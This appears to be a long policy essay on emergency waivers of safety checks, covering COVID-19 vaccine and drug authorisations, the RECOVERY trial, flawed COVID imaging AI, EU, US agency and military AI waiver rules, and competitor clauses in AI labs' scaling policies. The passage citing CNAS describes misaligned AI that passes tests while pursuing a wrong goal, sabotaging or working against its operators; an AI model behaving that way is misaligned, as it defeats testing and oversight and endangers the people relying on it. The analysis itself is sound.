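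Pfizer and BioNTech's trial recorded eight cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Moderna's vaccine prevented 94% of cases in a trial of about 30,000 people. The FDA authorized both vaccines in December 2020 and a third from Johnson & Johnson in February 2021.

The threshold formula supports the stricter standard. A hospital patient with a 25% chance of dying had much to gain from a treatment that worked, whereas a healthy 30-year-old was very unlikely to die of COVID-19 and so had less to gain from a vaccine. Vaccines are also given to far more people. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in 10,000, giving it to 200 million people would seriously harm 20,000.

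Political pressure did less damage here too. FDLI recounts an allegation that the White House chief of staff told Hahn to resign unless the FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine by the end of that day. If so, the threat could have affected only the timing of the decision, because the trial had already finished. The evidence for hydroxychloroquine and plasma left far more room for wishful thinking.

An EUA was still a shortcut. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, eight months after its EUA. Dave Chokshi, then New York City's health commissioner, told the National Academies workshop that the vaccine EUAs had saved hundreds of thousands of lives. They are the best example from the pandemic of a dire status quo justifying early use. Even then, the FDA shortened the follow-up and the review but still required a trial.

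Even a very large trial leaves some risks unmeasured. In April 2021, American authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder among 6.8 million doses. The vaccine's trial had been far too small to measure such a rare risk, but authorities found it because they were monitoring recipients. The FDA later restricted the vaccine's use.

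As with the breast cancer transplants, early use also made later evidence harder to collect. Once people could get a vaccine outside a trial, volunteers began leaving the trials rather than risk staying on the placebo. The bioethicist Ruth Faden raised this problem at the workshop. It is a reason to collect the most important evidence before an EUA, which may end the best opportunity to get it.

### How RECOVERY got answers in 100 days

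RECOVERY's researchers wrote the trial's protocol in two days and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*. By June 5, 2020, the trial had recruited 11,197 patients, and 176 British hospitals eventually took part. Its initial funding was only £2.1 million, according to UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial*.

The trial was fast mostly because its design was simple. Nearly any hospital patient with COVID-19 could join. A website assigned treatments at random, and staff filled in one short form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive. Several drugs shared one comparison group, and researchers could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial.

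Britain also had advantages that a country can't create quickly. Its national research network already had nurses in place, and the four chief medical officers urged doctors, where possible, to use unproven treatments only in trials. Elsewhere, researchers competed for patients. Axfors and colleagues report that one in five of the almost 700 COVID-19 trials that began in the first quarter of 2020 tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. Many of these trials were too small to produce a clear answer.

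Within 100 days, RECOVERY had produced negative results for hydroxychloroquine and an HIV treatment. It had also shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, according to the University of Oxford's *RECOVERY trial*. British doctors began using the steroid within hours.

Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. In the trial, 17.8% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 14.0% of those not given it, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor who gambled on giving the drug to everyone would have helped the sickest patients but might have unknowingly harmed the rest.

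### What the delay cost

Some patients died during those 100 days because nobody yet knew that dexamethasone worked. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calculates that the drug saved about 260 lives among the 6,980 patients whom British hospitals admitted in the month after the announcement. That rate, 3.7 lives per 100 admissions, gives a basis for estimating the earlier deaths.

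RECOVERY recruited 11,197 people, about 13% of Britain's COVID-19 hospital patients in the first wave, which puts the total at about 86,000. If doctors had known from the start whom to treat with dexamethasone, about 3,200 more of those patients might have survived. This rough estimate assumes that all hospitals would have used the drug correctly.

But doctors deciding without a trial in March 2020 would probably not have chosen dexamethasone, because the World Health Organization was then advising against routine use of steroids for COVID-19. The popular untested treatment was hydroxychloroquine, which 59% of one group of New York hospital patients received that spring. If British hospitals had given it to the 71% of patients whose doctors didn't rule it out, about 1,200 more people would have died, assuming the higher death rate with the drug in RECOVERY was a real effect. So waiting for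 the trial led to many more deaths than if doctors had known from the start what worked, but skipping it could easily have led to deaths too.

The later gains were much larger than the loss. *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19* projected that the drug could save about 12,000 lives in Britain and 650,000 worldwide in the second half of 2020. The global figure could be less than half that if the drug works less well where oxygen is scarce. The University of Oxford's *RECOVERY trial celebrates two-year anniversary of life-saving dexamethasone result* (2022) repeats a later estimate of one million lives saved in nine months. These figures come from models rather than counts of survivors, but even a small fraction of either global estimate would far exceed the 3,200.

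Enrolling more patients would have been a better way to reduce the delay. If RECOVERY had recruited 26% of patients instead of 13%, it could have reached the same numbers in about half the time. Governments can also save time by risking money instead of patients' health. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, the chair credits the British government's willingness to fund vaccine development "at risk", before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. If a vaccine had failed its trial, taxpayers would have lost money, but nobody would have received a useless vaccine.

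### AI models that learned the wrong thing

AI developers responded to the pandemic as quickly as drug researchers did, but with much weaker evidence. In April 2020, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues published the first version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review of models that estimated who had the disease or who would become seriously ill. Some models used AI and others used conventional statistics. In the first version, the reviewers examined 31 models and found all of them at high risk of bias, meaning they would probably perform worse in practice than their developers reported. By early 2021 the reviewers had examined 232 models and found only two promising enough to recommend for further testing.

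Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, looked only at AI that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, examined 415 more closely, and reviewed in depth the 62 that passed basic checks of quality and documentation. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

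The failures had ordinary causes. Many developers had data from too few patients, or never tested their models at hospitals other than those that supplied the training data. Some used public image collections assembled from earlier collections, so the same X-ray could appear in both the training and test data. This overlap could make a model seem more accurate than it was.

Other models learned to recognise features that merely accompanied the disease. Several developers took their non-COVID images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score almost perfectly by telling children from adults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that such models also relied on marks at the edges of the image and on how the patient was positioned, and that their accuracy fell sharply at new hospitals.

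A very high score was therefore weak evidence for premise 2. Researchers had a plausible theory but too little data on hydroxychloroquine, whereas for many of these models they had impressive data on the wrong question. These reviews covered published models, so they don't show that every commercial product failed, but a hospital had no good reason to assume a product was better unless its maker had published a proper test.

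Later work found some better models. In their last update, in 2022, Wynants and colleagues assessed 606 models or tests of models for predicting who would catch COVID-19 or how ill patients would become. They rated 29 at low risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 545 at high risk. The low-risk models included QCovid, a statistical model built from millions of English health records. In February 2021, the government used it to identify another 1.7 million people to vaccinate early and advise to stay at home. QCovid was useful because its developers had a very large, representative set of records and other researchers could check the model.

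The reviewers had meanwhile stopped following models for diagnosis, because ordinary tests became widely available after the summer of 2020. Those tests removed much of the original reason for using unverified X-ray software. The wait for a swab result had been days in March 2020, but a year later there was often a test that took half an hour. An AI tool that passed proper testing in Oxford, using routine blood tests and vital signs, gave emergency doctors a result only about 15 minutes sooner than a rapid swab. A developer who justified a rushed tool by the shortage of tests would have been relying on a status quo that was about to improve.

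Hospitals could have tested imaging AI in randomised trials, much as RECOVERY tested drugs. Software is easier to randomise than drugs, since a computer can show its reading to the doctor for half of patients and hide it for the rest. The hospital can then compare how many in each group die, need intensive care or return after being sent home. No imaging tool had a trial like that close to RECOVERY's scale in the first wave.

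### AI devices with an EUA

The FDA authorized a few AI devices. In May 2020 it authorized emergency use of a tool from Eko that looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram. The following month it authorized software from CLEW that predicts which intensive care patients are about to deteriorate. Both gave doctors an extra warning and left the decisions to them, so a useless tool would have done limited harm, although false alarms take up staff time.

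CLEW won ordinary FDA clearance in early 2021, which is how an EUA is supposed to end. Evidence also accumulated for tools like Eko's. In a randomised trial of 22,641 ordinary patients, a Mayo Clinic algorithm for the same task raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. The trial didn't show that patients lived longer, and few of them had COVID-19, so it supports the technology more than the emergency use.

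A third device shows why the restrictions in an EUA matter. In March 2021, the FDA authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that uses light sensors and machine learning to look for signs of infection in people without a fever. In a hospital study of 467 people, it flagged 98.6% of those with COVID-19 and cleared 94.5% of those without it. Only 69 participants were infected, so the 98.6% figure is less certain than it looks.

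Suppose a school used the armband on 10,000 people, of whom 1% were infected. It would correctly flag about 99 people and wrongly flag about 545, so only about 15% of those flagged would have the disease. That is acceptable if the people flagged then take a proper test, but not if the school treats the result as a diagnosis. The FDA authorized the armband only for screening.

Early in the pandemic, the FDA relaxed its rules too far for ordinary COVID-19 tests, letting companies sell some before it had checked them. Poor tests reached the market, and some officials promoted inaccurate antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, told the National Academies workshop that tests shouldn't enter the market "sight unseen". He recommended setting up a central laboratory to check them before the next emergency. Imaging software could be checked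 in a similar way, against a shared, private collection of X-rays from many hospitals. Such a check would have exposed the models that recognised children rather than COVID-19.

### How the emergency ended

The American emergency had several legal parts, and they ended years apart:

| Date | What ended or will end |
|---|---|
| May 11, 2023 | The general public health emergency |
| June 29, 2026 | The official finding that circumstances justified emergency use |
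| December 26, 2026 | EUAs for COVID-19 devices, including tests and software |
| June 29, 2027 | EUAs for COVID-19 drugs and biological products |

The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026) explains that the general emergency and the EUA declarations rest on different laws, so the end of one doesn't end the other. Device makers therefore kept their emergency permission for more than three and a half years after the general emergency expired. According to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), HHS said it was ending the declarations because approved COVID-19 treatments were widely available, and that the long notice would give companies time to seek full approval.

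Older emergencies have lasted even longer. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* still lists tests for H7N9 bird flu from 2013 and for Ebola from 2014 as current EUAs. This may be reasonable, since a test for a disease that could return is worth having, and an EUA lets laboratories use it at once. But Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School pointed out at the workshop that Congress had meant EUAs to be temporary responses to acute threats.

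The FDA has some ways to push companies to seek approval. It must review each EUA periodically, and if an EUA lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the company in writing what is preventing approval. Its guidance also states that an EUA is not a long-term alternative to approval. Still, a company that can already sell its product has less reason to pay for a trial that might show the product doesn't work.

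Revocation was much faster than expiry when there was good evidence. The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's EUA ten days after the RECOVERY trial stopped enrolling patients for the drug. However, that evidence came mainly from Britain. If Britain had also given the drug without a comparison group, the FDA could still have revoked the EUA, but would have had much less reason to.

An EUA with a fixed end date would put more of the burden on the company, which would have to produce new evidence to keep its authorization. The date would need some flexibility, because withdrawing a useful ventilator during an epidemic could kill people. For software, the FDA could also use a renewal to check what the company had changed. The FDA already tells makers of authorized devices to contact it before modifying them, since some changes need a new EUA.

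The December 2026 deadline has an exception. If a manufacturer has applied for ordinary permission and the FDA has accepted the application for review by then, the agency generally doesn't intend to object if the company keeps distributing the device during the review. Some unapproved devices could therefore still be in use in 2027, nearly seven years after the first declaration.

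## Emergency waivers for AI in law and military policy

Governments have written emergency exceptions for AI, similar to the FDA's emergency powers over medical products. These exceptions cover police software, systems that decide on benefits, and weapons. They vary widely in what counts as an emergency and in whether anyone outside the organisation using the AI can check that one exists.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

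The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in policing, border control and hiring. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 lets people use a system before that assessment is finished.

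Normally they need permission from a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must have an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. It can authorise a specific system only in its own country and for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. It must also tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission decides that the authorisation was unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

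In a more urgent case, police or civil protection services can start using a system without authorisation, as long as they request it during the use or soon afterwards. There must be an urgent and exceptional public security reason, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety. If the authority refuses, they have to stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This would prevent a suspect from being convicted on the output, but it wouldn't reverse anything police had already done because of it, such as raiding the wrong house.

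Article 46 lets an authority authorise a system before its assessment is finished, but only if the authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, the normal assessment is an internal check by the provider, so a system authorised in an emergency could get more outside scrutiny than one that enters use normally. That depends on the authority checking the system independently, though, and an authority with two days to decide may have little evidence beyond the provider's claims.

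Article 46 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover many of the cases where people feel most desperate. A hospital's X-ray software is a medical device, so the exemptions in medical device law apply instead. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 46 currently has very little to waive because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This postponement exempts far more systems than Article 46 is ever likely to. Until those dates, the Act doesn't require providers to complete the assessment, so a police force can use an unassessed system without claiming an emergency.

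### High-impact AI in US agencies

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The National Law Review describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, keep humans overseeing it, and give people a way to appeal.

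An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in context and determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The waiver has no fixed end date, but the officer can revoke it at any time.

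The first ground for a waiver is close to premise 4 of the argument from a dire status quo, because the officer has to find that the check would do more harm than skipping it. Suppose a flood has cut off several towns and an agency has software that can pick out stranded people in aerial photographs. People would die if the agency spent a month testing the software, and a rescue crew would quickly notice if it sent them to an empty roof. The second ground is much weaker, because an official can call almost any delay an impediment to critical operations without estimating what harm the untested system might do.

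The officer also works for the agency that wants to use the system. Some agencies have tightened the rule themselves. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Even a careful waiver procedure does little good if an agency can avoid it by deciding that its system isn't high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the required practices to systems they were already using. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses that month, which exempted them from the requirements. They included Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, so the reclassification may well be right.

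### Urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the American rules for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces start using them in operations. For the second approval, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, lawyers have reviewed it, and operators have clear procedures for switching it off.

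Any of the officials who conduct these reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that term, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to review the weapon later.

The waiver applies only to the senior review. Other parts of the directive still require realistic testing and a legal review of the weapon. But the senior officials would have checked whether the tests were good enough, and without them, the staff of a rushed programme may end up judging their own results. The Pentagon's independent test office still evaluates the weapons under its oversight, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

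Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for continuing to allow such waivers. The United States Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, but nothing happens automatically when that time runs out.

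Some weapons don't need the senior review even in peacetime. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have only seconds to respond, so the directive exempts autonomous systems that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. These systems may fire only at objects such as missiles and drones, and an operator has to be able to stop them. Because officials wrote this exemption in advance, nobody has to decide during an attack whether the situation is desperate enough to skip the review.

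The normal standard also makes allowances for war. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Someone who requests a waiver only because war is dangerous therefore counts that danger twice. They need to show that this particular review would take too long.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if the update shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as a current requirement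 in *Winning by the Rules* (2026).

Congress might also write the review into law. Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would do this and set up a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

### The January 2026 strategy

The directive treats a waiver as an exception, but a strategy Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 applies emergency reasoning to military AI in general. In the memo, he tells what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026) to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

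The memo backs this up with orders:

- Seven "pace-setting" projects must give their first demonstrations within six months and report their progress every month. They include AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion when it buys models.
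- AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" of the product.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible barriers.
- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth doesn't compare the two risks in the published memo. He doesn't say what could go wrong with imperfectly aligned AI, how likely it is, or how much harm a delay of a month or a year would do. He mentions classified annexes, which may contain such estimates. But the sentence covers every AI system in the department, and no single comparison could be right for all of them. An agent that helps choose targets has to be much more reliable than a chatbot that drafts travel forms, because its mistakes can hurt people.

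Hegseth's sentence is true on its mildest reading. No AI is perfectly aligned, so a military that waited for perfection would never deploy one. RAND's researchers made a similar point about driverless cars. But "imperfect" can describe a model that occasionally makes up a reference or one that sabotages its operators, and officials can't tell from the sentence which imperfections are serious enough to justify waiting.

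The Barrier Removal Board could matter more than the directive's waiver. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing even in an emergency, but it is department policy rather than a statute, so the memo's wording would apparently allow the board to waive that testing. Congress must be told about waivers under the directive, but it's less clear that Congress would be told about a waiver from the board. The memo doesn't mention the directive, and the department may never use the board this way.

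The board also has authority over many systems that the directive doesn't cover. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer isn't itself a weapon, and the directive explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

Trump's June memorandum is more balanced than Hegseth's. It too calls for faster adoption, but it requires "rigorous" testing and says military AI must be reliable and controllable. An official could cite it to insist on a test.

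### Acting as if at war

Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war can change whether an AI tool should be deployed before it is tested. Suppose a tool would save 400 lives over a two-year war, at a steady rate, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cause 400 deaths instead. A three-month test would catch half of such faults, and nobody would notice the others during the war.

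If the war has already begun, deploying the tool immediately saves 320 lives on average (0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 400). Testing it first saves slightly fewer, about 298, because the force goes without the tool for an eighth of the war.

In peacetime, no lives are lost by testing first unless war breaks out before the test ends. If war comes later, testing first saves 340 lives on average, compared with 320 without the test. So the department should run the test unless war is about as likely to start in those three months as in all the years afterwards. If officials pretend that the war has already started, they will skip a test that was worth running.

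Even in a real war, a quicker test can be worth the wait. If the test took one month instead of three, testing first would save about 326 lives, more than deploying at once would. Speeding up the test may therefore be the most useful response to urgency.

Wood and Hamilton suggest a way to do that. They accept that slow reviews can be "strategically disastrous". Ukraine's forces adapt their drones and software within days, while reviewing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version. But they think it unwise to cut corners on the law, and no reform of the bureaucracy would make these systems easy to test. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, at each company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. These advisers might grow too sympathetic to the company, but they would find many problems before those problems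 became expensive to fix.

### AI on ships and with the Marines

The Department of the Navy has since adopted Hegseth's trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy calls for running large language models and AI agents directly on warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units. The systems must keep working when an enemy jams or cuts communications, and sailors and marines would build their own applications on them. The department will measure how long it takes to turn new data into a military response.

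Putting the models on board makes sense because a ship that depends on a distant data centre could lose its AI at the start of a battle, when the crew needs it most. But isolation also makes errors harder to correct. If one crew discovers that its model misidentifies fishing boats, it may be unable to warn other ships, and engineers ashore can't send a fix. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks, but a crew at sea would need enough expertise to notice a fault and switch the system off without outside help.

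The Navy's plan also creates an "AI War Council", which would approve in advance wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment. This could work well if the council decides in peacetime which tests each system must pass before the looser rules apply to it. Sailors would then know what to expect, and nobody would have to invent a standard during a war. Approving the removal of the tests in advance would work badly, because the council's members might know much more about how the systems fail by the time war came.

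### The case for speed

Losing a war, or fighting with worse tools than the enemy's, also kills people. If a review delays an update that helps a drone cope with new jamming, it adds to the danger for soldiers who rely on that drone. The Decoder reports that one Navy AI programme cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Commanders who can redo a plan in minutes when the enemy moves may send fewer crews out on outdated plans.

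The status quo also includes what adversaries do. Researchers at Georgetown University found procurement requests in which China's military sought AI for unmanned combat vehicles and tracking ships. The race may not be as close as officials claim, but an American delay wouldn't stop China's projects. War is also an immediate concern for the officials making these choices. The Decoder notes that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes in the war against Iran.

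Commanders may also be too cautious without pressure from above. An officer who approves a faulty system can expect an investigation, while hardly anyone investigates deaths that an undeployed system would have prevented. Hegseth's instructions could correct that bias. Wide use in low-risk jobs also produces experience that laboratory tests can't. The department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. If most of them use it for office work, they can find many of its weaknesses with little harm.

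### Unreliable weapons make a force weaker

The best objection to Hegseth's sentence comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *Off Target* (2026) agrees that the military should adopt AI urgently, but argues that as models become more capable, the main limit on their military value will be whether commanders can trust them, and that the advantage will go to whoever can field systems "they can actually rely on". If so, alignment helps win wars, and a force that neglects it to move faster may end up behind.

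Failures of conventional software have already killed troops. In 1991, a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot is a defensive system aimed at objects, similar to those the directive exempts from senior review, so even a narrow exemption can lead to deaths.

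CNAS explains why misaligned AI could be harder to deal with than a faulty Patriot. Engineers can trace an error through ordinary code, but nobody can work out a neural network's behaviour by inspecting its billions or trillions of parameters. A misaligned system can also pass its tests because the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour in them. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. War constantly changes the conditions a system faces, because the enemy tries to create situations that nobody trained for. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them.

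CNAS acknowledges that the worst behaviour so far has appeared in contrived experiments rather than in real use. It recommends measures that still allow agencies to move quickly, such as buying from at least two independent developers and running exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its operators. An agency could do both while its first systems handle routine work.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticizes the argument that a supposed arms race with China justifies lower AI safety standards. The paper predates Hegseth's memo, which relies on the same reasoning. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower standards could create the weakness they are supposed to prevent, since adversaries can exploit unreliable AI once the military and critical infrastructure depend on it.

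The main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. He worked during a nuclear arms race and supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan, yet he proposed an explicit limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. The comparison is imperfect because a delay in opening a nuclear power station was unlikely to provoke an enemy attack. But it shows that someone can take an arms race seriously and still state how much risk is too much, which Hegseth's memo doesn't do.

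Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that AI performs well enough for military use. There is less reason for that doubt now than in 2025, because models have become much more capable. Their point about limits doesn't depend on that doubt, since a very capable system can do more damage when it fails.

### Who can say that the emergency is over

A real emergency can justify skipping a check, but people can also claim an emergency to avoid a check they find inconvenient. A rule can guard against this by requiring a specific emergency, limiting how long the exception lasts, and having someone other than the user review it.

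| Rule | Must the emergency be specific? | Must the exception end? | Who decides, and who else reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46 | Yes, with an exceptional reason for a named system | Yes, it lasts only while the provider completes the assessment | A national authority decides, and the Commission can overrule it |
| M-25-21 | No, an impediment to critical operations is enough, but the waiver must name the system | No fixed date | The agency's own AI officer decides, and OMB receives a report |
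| Directive 3000.09 | Partly, since nobody has defined "urgent military need" | No, but Congress must learn the expected duration | The Deputy Secretary decides, and Congress receives a notice |
| January 2026 strategy | No, officials must always act as if at war | No | A board inside the department decides, with no outside review in the published text |

The rules get looser as the possible harm gets larger. Part of the reason is that armed forces need to keep test results from their enemies, and a war can move faster than a committee. Neither problem rules out review by someone who can keep secrets. Congress already accepts classified annexes to the notices it receives, and the EU lets police use an AI system in an emergency and request authorisation afterwards. A military waiver could let a commander use a weapon immediately and have someone outside the programme review it within a few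 weeks.

The push for contracts that allow "any lawful use" removes another outside check, the limits suppliers set on their systems. Liang recounts that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon retaliated. The government reasonably worries that a supplier able to switch off a system during a battle endangers the troops using it. But if companies can't set limits, the case for review by Congress or an independent test office becomes stronger.

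Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon whose senior review has been waived can stay in service indefinitely. The easiest improvement would be to give the waiver an end date. If it expired after 90 days, the department could renew it whenever the need was still urgent, and would by then have 90 days of results to examine. Trump's June memorandum already sets a time limit on exceptions in a less dangerous area. It directs agencies to drop AI suppliers that repeatedly violate its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year each for suppliers they can't do without.

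## When the threat is a rival's AI

The Pentagon is hurrying partly because of what China might deploy, and AI companies make a similar argument about one another. They argue that a careless competitor will release a dangerous system anyway, so a careful company that holds back doesn't prevent the danger and may even increase it by letting the careless competitor take the lead.

In this version of the argument, the dire status quo consists of other people's decisions. Heart disease progresses at the same rate whatever AI companies do, but a competitor may speed up or slow down in response to the first company. A company that treats its competitors' plans as fixed can therefore get premise 1 wrong.

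### How Anthropic's emergency clause grew

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published.

The original policy set out the safeguards Anthropic needed in place before its models reached each new level of capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

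There was always an exception, though, and it grew:

| Version | What a rival would have to do | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Create an "extreme emergency", for example by scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without "equivalent" safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
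| 3.0 (February 2026) | Nothing | Go ahead without the strongest safeguards, unless certain conditions apply |

The 2023 example was close to self-defence. It involved "a clearly bad actor" who would probably cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and AI had to be useful for stopping them. Under the 2024 clause, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough for Anthropic to lower its own, even if it didn't expect that to help anyone.

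Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone. It kept the safeguards it already had. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it didn't commit to doing so.

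Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal when nobody knows how careful competitors are, because that doubt is now a reason to go ahead without the strong safeguards rather than keep them.

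Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but says it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". No later version seems to have appeared by mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than an August risk report.

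Preparing for an emergency is sensible, but an emergency plan normally takes effect when the emergency starts. Anthropic could have kept the implied pause until a careless competitor appeared. Instead, it dropped the pause in advance.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. The first two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The company considers it met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation is probably doubling the pace of AI progress.

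| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until this is possible |
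| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether one is. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. A single close competitor releases it from the first promise, and a single careless one releases it from the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The first promise will therefore seldom apply.

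Anthropic may soon have to decide which situation it is in. Zinner reports that in a November 10 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and it doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold. Anthropic concedes in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

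### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes a similar exception. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

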